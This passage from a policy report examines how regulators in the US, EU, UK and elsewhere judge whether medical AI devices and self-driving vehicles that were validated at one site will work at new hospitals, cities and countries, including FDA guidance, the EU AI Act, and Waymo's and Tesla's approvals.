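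Three sites are enough to expose a model that works only where its developers built it, but they show little about how much hospitals vary. If all three meet a standard, one can be 95% confident only that at least 37% of similar hospitals would too, by the same calculation used earlier for nine hospitals. The results for each site may also be imprecise, because the FDA doesn't expect manufacturers to include enough patients to draw a firm conclusion about a subgroup unless they make a specific claim about it.

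The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images. Suppose an app detects 90% of cases in the photographs it accepts. If it rejects 5% of photographs, it finds about 86 of every 100 cases. At a clinic with older cameras, it might reject 30% and find only 63, even though it still detects 90% of cases in the photographs it accepts. The FDA recommends checking how many images the software rejects and recalculating its performance with every rejected image counted as an error.

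FDA issued the guidance in January 2025 and still listed it as a draft on its website in July 2026. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, since "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation. Reviewers can still ask for more evidence about a particular device.

After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The FDA acknowledges in the draft that testing before launch may not control every risk, because patients, equipment and users change. But it generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for devices cleared through 510(k), unless the rules for that type of device include one. It can make such a plan a condition of premarket approval. Incident reports are a weak substitute, since a missed case of sepsis can look like an ordinary late diagnosis, and people may not connect it with the software.

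### Evidence from other countries

The FDA accepts clinical data from abroad under regulation 21 CFR 812.28, which has applied to new studies since February 2019. The manufacturer must state that the study followed good clinical practice, including review by an independent ethics committee and informed consent, and must supply details of the investigators and sites. The FDA must also be able to verify the data, by inspection if necessary.

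These conditions concern whether the study was ethical and its data are reliable. A flawless trial in Seoul can satisfy all of them and still poorly predict how the device will perform in rural Texas. Under a separate rule for premarket approval, if an application relies on foreign data alone, the data must be applicable to the American population and medical practice.

In its draft guidance for AI devices, the FDA wants manufacturers who validate on foreign data to explain in more detail how the foreign patients compare with Americans in demographics and in the prevalence, presentation and progression of disease, and how medical practice differs. It warns that AI devices may need a higher share of American data than other devices because they can be more sensitive to peculiarities in the data, but it sets no minimum.

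Reweighting can correct for differences in patient mix and prevalence, but not for concept shift caused by differences in medical practice. A manufacturer can describe these practice differences in detail without knowing how they affect the error rate.

### Changing the software for one hospital

A manufacturer that wants to adapt cleared software to a new hospital may need a new submission, since American rules require one for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. A plan has three parts:

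1. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change, and what results the change must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

A plan can cover changes for a single site. The manufacturer must specify whether each change is global or local, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describes local changes as adaptations to a particular site or patient. These changes must stay within the device's intended use.

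In an invented example, a plan lets the manufacturer of a sepsis alarm reset the alert threshold at each new hospital. The protocol requires at least 250 local sepsis cases and a new threshold that catches at least 75% of sepsis cases among later patients. Under the plan, the manufacturer could introduce a threshold that catches 80% without a further submission, but couldn't introduce one that catches 68%.

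| Change to a cleared alarm | New FDA submission? |
|---|---|
| A hospital picks one of the thresholds included in the clearance | No |
| The manufacturer adapts the alarm to one hospital exactly as an authorised plan describes | No |
| The manufacturer makes a planned change but departs from the agreed tests | Probably |
| The manufacturer retrains the model without a plan | Yes, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
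| The manufacturer offers an alarm cleared for adults for use in children | Yes |

The plan authorises the manufacturer to make changes, so a hospital can't use it to justify retraining the software itself. FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, so a promise to "optimise performance at every site" would be too vague.

A local change control plan is the closest American device law comes to requiring evidence from the target hospital. But it applies only when the manufacturer chooses to change the device. If the manufacturer installs the original alarm unchanged in a very different hospital, no rule requires a local test, even though the unchanged alarm may be more dangerous than a changed one.

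Improvements made under a plan also don't immediately raise the standard for competitors. When a device changed under a plan serves as the predicate for a later device, the law requires a comparison with the version the FDA authorised before the planned changes. The improved version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### Software that the FDA doesn't review

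Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device in 2016. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
- It supports a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

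A program that suggests an antibiotic and displays the published guideline behind its suggestion can meet all four conditions. A neural network that reads chest X-rays fails the first. Risk scores from hospital records are harder to classify, because a doctor may see the score and its main inputs but be unable to check how the model combined them. The FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026.

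None of the four conditions concerns whether the software works at more than one hospital. Epic's first sepsis model was deployed at hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance, and its weak results at many of them became known because hospital researchers tested it. A buyer of software outside FDA review has no FDA summary to consult and depends on the vendor, published studies and its own tests.

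### What a buyer can see

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for devices it clears. One of the more informative cases is IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), which detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs without a doctor interpreting them. According to the FDA's account of its 2018 decision, the manufacturer tested the device on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

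A buyer can learn from this that the test took place in more than three ordinary clinics, but it's much harder to learn how they differed. The analysis included 198 patients with the disease, about 20 per site, so the sensitivity at any one site would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. A clinic could compare its patients and cameras with those in the study, but couldn't tell from that whether it was likely to resemble the best site or the worst.

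Eric Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public documents for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The documents for 93 of them reported no test at more than one site. Some manufacturers may have given the FDA evidence from several sites that these documents left out, but a hospital choosing between products couldn't have known that.

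The 2025 draft would improve this if manufacturers followed it. The FDA recommends that public summaries give the size and source of the datasets, the patients' demographics, and how the manufacturer kept the test data independent. It recommends giving results by geographic site only in the labelling, which includes the instructions and other information that come with the device. A hospital may therefore have to ask the manufacturer for the labelling to see the results by site, the most useful figures, before it buys.

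### The European Union

A CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent organisation called a notified body must first check the evidence. Member states generally can't block a device that complies, so a manufacturer with a certificate from a German notified body can sell in all 27 member states. Their health systems probably differ more from each other than hospitals within one country do.

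EU law ties permission to a site when a hospital builds its own software. The Medical Device Regulation allows a hospital to make and use its own device without a CE mark under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity. If a legally separate hospital wants the same device, someone has to take it through the full CE-marking process. A hospital that modifies a CE-marked device enough to affect its compliance also takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

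The EU's AI Act deals more directly with differences between sites. Article 10(4) requires developers to train, validate and test a high-risk system on data that takes into account features particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where it will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), a system trained and tested on data reflecting that setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4).

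Suppose a manufacturer trains and tests a stroke detector on scans from German university hospitals and sells it to small county hospitals in Romania. The scanners, the patients and the delay before a scan may all differ. Neither article defines how closely the data must match the setting or how large a "setting" is, so the manufacturer might argue that both groups belong to a single setting, European hospitals. The manufacturer also writes the intended purpose. A narrow purpose, such as use in university hospitals, makes the presumption easier to obtain but excludes some customers.

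The presumption depends on where the data came from, not on how well the system performed. If the manufacturer trained and tested the detector in Romania and it missed a third of strokes there, the presumption under Article 10(4) could still apply. The detector would still have to meet the Act's separate accuracy requirement and the medical device rules. Data from the right setting makes it possible to estimate local performance reliably, but someone still has to decide whether that performance is good enough.

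These duties won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms. The original date was a year earlier, but the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for high-risk systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education.

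SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 10. Article 42 is in Section 5, but its presumption of compliance with Article 10(4) has no practical effect until Article 10(4) applies.

Industry groups wanted medical devices to follow a single set of rules, and the European Parliament proposed moving the devices to the part of the EU AI Act with fewer direct obligations. The final law moved machinery but not medical devices. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Commission may limit the Act's duties where a sector's own law contains equivalent AI requirements. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt an act clarifying these rules, and the duties for medical devices begin the same day. Manufacturers may therefore have to prepare for requirements that the Commission later removes.

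The Act will exempt high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas reports that the Omnibus clarifies that this exemption depends on whether at least one unit was on the market in time. A manufacturer that sells a sepsis alarm to one hospital in July 2028 could therefore sell the same design to hundreds of others in later years without meeting Article 10(4). The exemption leaves many such moves between hospitals outside the article.

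### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to rely on approvals by comparable foreign regulators instead of repeating their full reviews. MHRA says its reliance routes will cover devices that the FDA has authorised through 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval, and it intends to open the routes in 2027. The agency took a further step towards the necessary legislation on 8 May 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026).

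The plan for AI software has changed. The MHRA's *Statement of policy intent international recognition of medical devices* excluded software that a foreign regulator had approved by comparing it with a predicate, which ruled out everything cleared through 510(k). Rory Trust reports in *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach* that the government has reversed this exclusion. In the MHRA's *Response to international reliance UKCA marking and in vitro diagnostic devices consultation*, the government says it will implement three of the proposed routes and widen the scheme to include software.

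The reversal matters because the FDA clears most American AI devices through 510(k). A British hospital could then use software that the FDA judged, mainly on evidence from American hospitals, to be equivalent to an older American product. However, the law firm McDermott describes an extra check for software, in which the reviewer would look for evidence that differences between the approving country and Great Britain don't harm the device's safety or efficacy. The reviewer would also assess any change control plan.

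That check addresses the right question, but its value will depend on what evidence the MHRA accepts. A manufacturer might compare the ages and disease rates of American and British patients, which would not detect concept shift. Running the software silently on records from three NHS hospitals would provide far better evidence and need not take long for a common condition. If the MHRA accepts the patient comparison, most manufacturers will presumably provide nothing more.

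Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices for a transitional period, and Trust reports that the government has proposed accepting them indefinitely. The MHRA's *Medical devices regulations* includes a reliance route for EU-compliant devices that British rules place in a higher risk class. Reed Smith reports that in April 2026 the MHRA and the FDA agreed to explore mutual recognition, which would go further than reliance because each regulator would accept the other's decisions.

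Under Australia's reliance scheme, a manufacturer can support its application to the Therapeutic Goods Administration with approvals from comparable overseas regulators, including the FDA, Health Canada and European notified bodies. The Australian agency still makes its own decision and can select an application for a closer audit. Reliance avoids repeating laboratory tests of features that don't depend on location, such as electrical safety. It is harder to justify for a model's error rate, which can change between two hospitals in the same city.

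### Should every hospital test repeatedly?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that good results at a few outside hospitals can't establish that a model will work everywhere, or that it will keep working. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test regularly afterwards.

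The results for Epic's sepsis models support local testing, since the thresholds and the share of alarms that were true varied widely even between large health systems. Local testing also covers differences that no regulator could list in advance, such as a slow laboratory or a missing data feed.

The main objection to local testing is that small hospitals can't do it. Measuring an alarm's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 sepsis cases, by the calculation in the previous section. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year, 2% of them with sepsis, would need about four years to collect that many at 60 a year. The manufacturer would probably have changed the software by then. A small hospital may also have nobody who can extract the data and confirm which patients had sepsis.

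Even large hospitals find local testing difficult. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in 2024 that he didn't believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks, which suggests that patients at poorer hospitals get less protection from a system that relies on local testing.

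A proposed network of assurance laboratories would test products on data from many hospitals. The laboratories could spare each hospital much of the testing and publish how widely performance varies. But they could predict an untested hospital's performance only to within the range seen at other hospitals, which is often wide, and they couldn't detect a fault in that hospital's data feed. Groups of similar small hospitals could also pool their cases, though pooling can hide a problem at one of them.

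Hospitals can also learn something useful from less than a full validation. In a one-month silent trial, the hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would see about 250 patients. If the alarm flagged 40% of them when the manufacturer had predicted 15%, staff would know something was wrong before confirming any diagnoses. Such a trial can't measure how many cases the alarm misses, so it should supplement evidence from other hospitals. It seems reasonable to require a silent trial everywhere and reserve full local validation for hospitals or groups with enough cases.

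Some health systems already require more. Duke Health, in North Carolina, puts prediction models through a silent evaluation and then tests their effect on care before general use, and a committee must approve the model at each stage. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether the hospital can validate it on local patients, and to monitor the tool after launch. It is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation.

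## How do transport regulators carry an approval to new cities and countries?

Transport regulators handle a move to a new place in three main ways. California approves driverless cars for named areas, so a company needs permission for each area it adds. In Europe, one country's authority approves a vehicle type, and other countries rely on its certificate. The US federal government lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without government approval before sale, and makes them recall faulty ones.

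### California's permits for named areas

A company needs approval from two state agencies before it can sell driverless rides in a new part of California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive there, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers.

The company's application to the DMV must state the operational design domain, including the area. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the DMV issues the permit if the application is complete and the department is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company must amend its application and get approval before it drives in a larger area. The rules in force when Waymo applied in 2025 also required a summary of testing in the design domain, with locations, miles and collisions. They set no minimum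 mileage for each new area, so a company with a long record in one city could have a short one in the next.

The CPUC requires a passenger safety plan that covers matters such as how passengers find the right car and reach the company's staff, what happens if someone threatens them, and how disabled passengers get the same protection. The plan doesn't have to estimate a crash rate. A company submits a revised plan if its expansion would materially affect the existing one, and CPUC staff can approve the revision without a vote by the commissioners.

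On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved Waymo's latest expansion, which covered more of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo sent the CPUC its revised plan on 28 January 2026, and staff approved it on 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV's decision. The previous expansion, which added San José, took the CPUC only 54 days, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025). KTVU's *Waymo receives approval to expand services across the Bay Area, California* lists the 18 counties where Waymo may now operate.

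The 2026 decision does not discuss crash or test data from San Diego or Sacramento, because the staff only had to check that the safety plan met the CPUC's requirements, and the DMV was responsible for judging the driving.

San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys, and its taxicab committee both objected. The transit system feared that stalled Waymo cars would block streets or trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco during the December 2025 power failure. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that cities should have a say in where driverless cars operate. The taxicab committee objected to the loss of jobs. Waymo replied that the commission had already refused to give cities a veto.

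CPUC staff set both protests aside as policy objections, which their procedure doesn't allow, and said that safe driving was a matter for the DMV. But the DMV had approved the expansion a month before the San Francisco power failure, so it could not have considered it. In May, the staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and how it communicates with riders. The CPUC has also asked about the power failure in a separate rulemaking, where Waymo (2026) filed answers. Neither the staff's question nor the rulemaking has settled whether a stalled car could block a San Diego trolley.

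California's permit also doesn't depend on the company finishing its local tests. On the day of the approval, Waymo said it would continue to validate its technology in Sacramento, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*. The company therefore decides when it has enough local evidence to start. The DMV can still withdraw permission afterwards. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

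### Type approval in the European Union

Under type approval, a national authority checks one example of a vehicle type against shared rules, and the other member states accept its certificate. This works well for seat belts, which protect a passenger equally well in every country, but is harder to justify for software whose failure rate depends on the roads.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run on a predefined route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves in a car park. According to *EU ADS Type Approval*, an online summary, the manufacturer's file includes the operational design domain, the results of scenario tests and a plan for monitoring the vehicles in use.

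Under this regulation, the judgement that a vehicle type is sound carries over between EU member states, but local authorities decide where the vehicle may drive. Member states keep the right to regulate local transport services, and none of them has to designate an area or route for self-driving shuttles. A shuttle with a German type approval would still need permission for a route in Lyon, though the regulation doesn't require it to complete a set mileage there first.

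Since 2022 the EU has also limited the number of driverless vehicles, allowing them only for specific uses and in small series, according to Europalov's *(Utkast) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning* (2026). For passenger cars, a small series means up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The cap limits the harm if the safety evidence proves wrong, though it doesn't make any single vehicle safer.

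In 2026 the EU began to lift the cap for automated parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the technical rules, and a separate act lets manufacturers fit the technology to mass-produced cars, according to a UK government memorandum. Driverless taxis appear to remain under the cap. Starting with parking makes sense because car parks are small, have slow traffic and are fairly similar from one country to the next.

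### Tesla's Dutch approval

Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 lets a manufacturer apply for approval of a new technology that conflicts with existing European rules. *Chapter VII New Technologies or New Concepts* requires the manufacturer to explain the conflict and provide test results proving that the technology ensures at least the level of safety those rules would have ensured. The national authority can then issue a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It sends the file to the other member states, and any of them may accept the approval in writing. After the member states vote, the Commission makes the final decision for the whole EU.

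On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, used Article 39 to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the evidence. RDW made more than 1,000 test runs, over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe and compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. Tesla carried out 4,500 track tests and 13,000 ride-alongs, according to The Next Web (2026).

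Tesla has a far longer record in the United States, but RDW says the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. If so, American mileage is weak evidence about the European system, and differences between American and European roads may weaken it further.

The European record of 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) is short for a claim about crashes. Human drivers would have about four injury crashes over that distance at the rate in Waymo's American benchmark. Even if Tesla's system halved that rate, chance could easily hide the difference. RDW doesn't say which events it compared, and it may have relied on more frequent ones, such as hard braking.

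RDW described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems when it explained the provisional approval, but as at least as safe in the explanation it published after a parliamentary debate in June. The second claim is weaker and easier to support, and it is closer to what Article 39 requires.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define a relevant incident. At the American death rate used earlier, about 0.16 deaths would be expected over that distance, so a system no safer than average driving would still have an 85% chance of having none. RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, which should reveal frequent problems sooner.

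Those 24 million kilometres also include no winter driving, since all of them were driven between April and June. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* reports that Jukka Juhola, a Finnish official, asked colleagues whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Others asked how the system would handle elk. RDW says it tested in extreme weather, but its tests can't provide a failure rate for months of driving on ice, and neither can reweighting the Dutch record.

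### Accept, test or wait

Other countries have used the choice Article 39 gives them in different ways. On 8 September, Slovenia became the sixth country to allow the system, and nearly a dozen have now followed the Dutch example, with Italy the largest to begin a rollout, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla’s Autopilot*. A Danish official was impressed by how the system handled rush hour in Copenhagen. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), has been assessing the system "particularly in Finnish conditions".

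France began testing two cars in September to see how they performed on French roads and check the Dutch and Tesla data. A two-car test can reveal a misread road sign within days, but it is too small to measure a crash rate. France had said it wouldn't authorise the system as it stood, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. By 4 December it had decided to vote for EU-wide approval, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

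Much of the dispute has been about speed rather than road conditions. Drivers could set the car to exceed the limit by up to 50%. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that states should reject this function. According to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026), RDW approved a lower cap of 10% in November. Where the limit is 50 km/h, drivers can now set the car to 55 km/h instead of 75. The change probably makes the system safer, but the Dutch mileage up to June came from cars with the old setting.

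The member states may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the vote passes, the approval will be valid in every member state, including any that voted against it. Finland would then have to admit the system whatever its own assessment found. If the Commission refuses authorisation, RDW must revoke the provisional approval six months later.

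People outside government can't check the evidence. ETSC asked for the data behind RDW's safety claim to be made public, and RDW says type-approval files contain commercially sensitive information. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. Other authorities receive the file under Article 39, but a researcher who wanted to know how much of the driving took place in snow would have to rely on what those authorities said.

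### The UN regulation and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UN's new regulation on automated driving would extend type approval to driverless cars in many more countries. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It will be UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), and covers cars, buses and lorries. UN News expected it to enter into force within about a month, but the objection period mentioned earlier runs until the end of January 2027.

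The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use. It must support the case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. It must also fit the car with a recorder that stores safety data. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, but each country still decides under its own traffic laws whether a car may drive itself.

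How useful such an approval is abroad depends on how the manufacturer describes the operational design domain. If a Japanese approval covers only expressways in Japan, it doesn't help much in France. If it covers "motorways in dry weather" anywhere, the Japanese authority has to judge French motorways that its inspectors may never have seen.

The United States doesn't take part in this system of mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel UN text that sets similar requirements for testing, safety cases and monitoring. Countries without type approval can adopt the text into their own law, but it doesn't oblige them to accept anyone else's certificate.

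Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally to be authorised, and the authorisation states where and in what circumstances it may do so. The government must set safety principles that aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company could support its application with a safety record from Phoenix, but it would have to show that the record applies to the British roads where the car would drive.

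The Act also gives local authorities the power that San Diego wanted. A driverless service that resembles a taxi needs a permit, which the government can't grant without the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority. That authority might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting taxi drivers, but it can also point out local hazards before the service begins. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

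### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA, the federal regulator, checks afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but not how well software drives, so a car with ordinary controls needs no federal approval to drive itself in any city. The Los Angeles Times reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, needed an exemption before it could charge for rides because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals.

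NHTSA relies on reports and recalls instead. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They don't have to report the miles driven in each city, so the reports alone can't show whether a system crashes more often in Austin than in Phoenix.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must recall every affected vehicle, wherever it drives. A fault found at one site therefore leads to repairs at all of them, as with Waymo's school-bus recall. Neither California's permits nor Article 39 extends repairs to other sites as directly.

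The drawback is that people at the new site are exposed before anyone has evidence from there. In the earlier monitoring example, detecting a failure rate twice the limit took about 14 failures on average. Tesla's system was also already in wide use when a congressman asked NHTSA in 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel.

States can add their own rules, so California can require a permit. A company that finds one state too strict can start in another, so the earliest safety records may come from the states that required the least evidence.

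### Standards that count operating history

Several engineering standards let a manufacturer use a system's past operation as evidence of safety if the new use is similar enough. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that assessors often either reuse the whole record or discard it. They count retraining a model as a change of context, just like moving to a new city.

| Standard or principle | What has to be similar | Can a retrained controller use the old record? |
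|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems | The system's configuration and its conditions of use | Only if an analysis shows that the change doesn't affect safety |
| ISO 26262, for road vehicles | Design and use, which must be identical or nearly so | Rarely, for the same reason |
| "Globally at least equivalent", in rail | Function, operating conditions and environment | As a benchmark that the new version has to match |
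| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Whatever the safety case relies on | Yes, if the safety case justifies it |

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 call evidence from past operation "proven in use". Under IEC 61508, the mix of situations in a record used as statistical evidence should match the mix in the new use. A record with 10% rain would not meet that condition in a city with 40% rain, even if the controller handled rain equally well in both.

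ISO 26262 also requires about 1.2 billion hours of operation without a relevant incident for functions whose failure would be most dangerous. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 14 million hours, so the requirement is nearly 90 times as long. It is meant for components, such as a brake controller used in millions of cars, rather than a whole driving system.

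Retraining makes these conditions almost impossible to meet. It can change millions of numbers in a neural network at once, and nobody can confine the effects to one kind of situation, whereas with ordinary software an engineer can often show that a change to the door locks can't affect the brakes. A strict assessor would therefore restart the mileage count with each release. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets retrained software every six weeks, each version accumulates 24 million miles, less than a tenth of the 275 million needed to support a claim about deaths.

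The rail principle is more flexible because it compares two systems without requiring them to be the same. Under EU rail rules, an assessor can compare a new system with a reference system that has an acceptable record in similar conditions. If they differ, the railway has to show that the new one is at least as safe. A retrained controller could pass by outperforming the old version in tests, though this comparison needs new evidence. France applies a similar principle to automated road transport on predefined routes and in predefined areas.

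"Globally" here refers to the overall level of safety, so greater safety in one condition can make up for less in another. A move to the invented city with poor drainage could therefore pass if it rarely rained there.

UL 4600 requires the manufacturer to argue in its safety case why old evidence still applies, and to revisit that argument when the software or the operating conditions change. It sets no required mileage or degree of similarity. This suits learned controllers better than a demand for identical conditions, but the result depends on how hard the assessor questions the argument. Conservative Bayesian inference could make part of the argument explicit by counting the old record as partial evidence. The version by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues covers a change of place with the software held fixed, and they leave retraining to future work.
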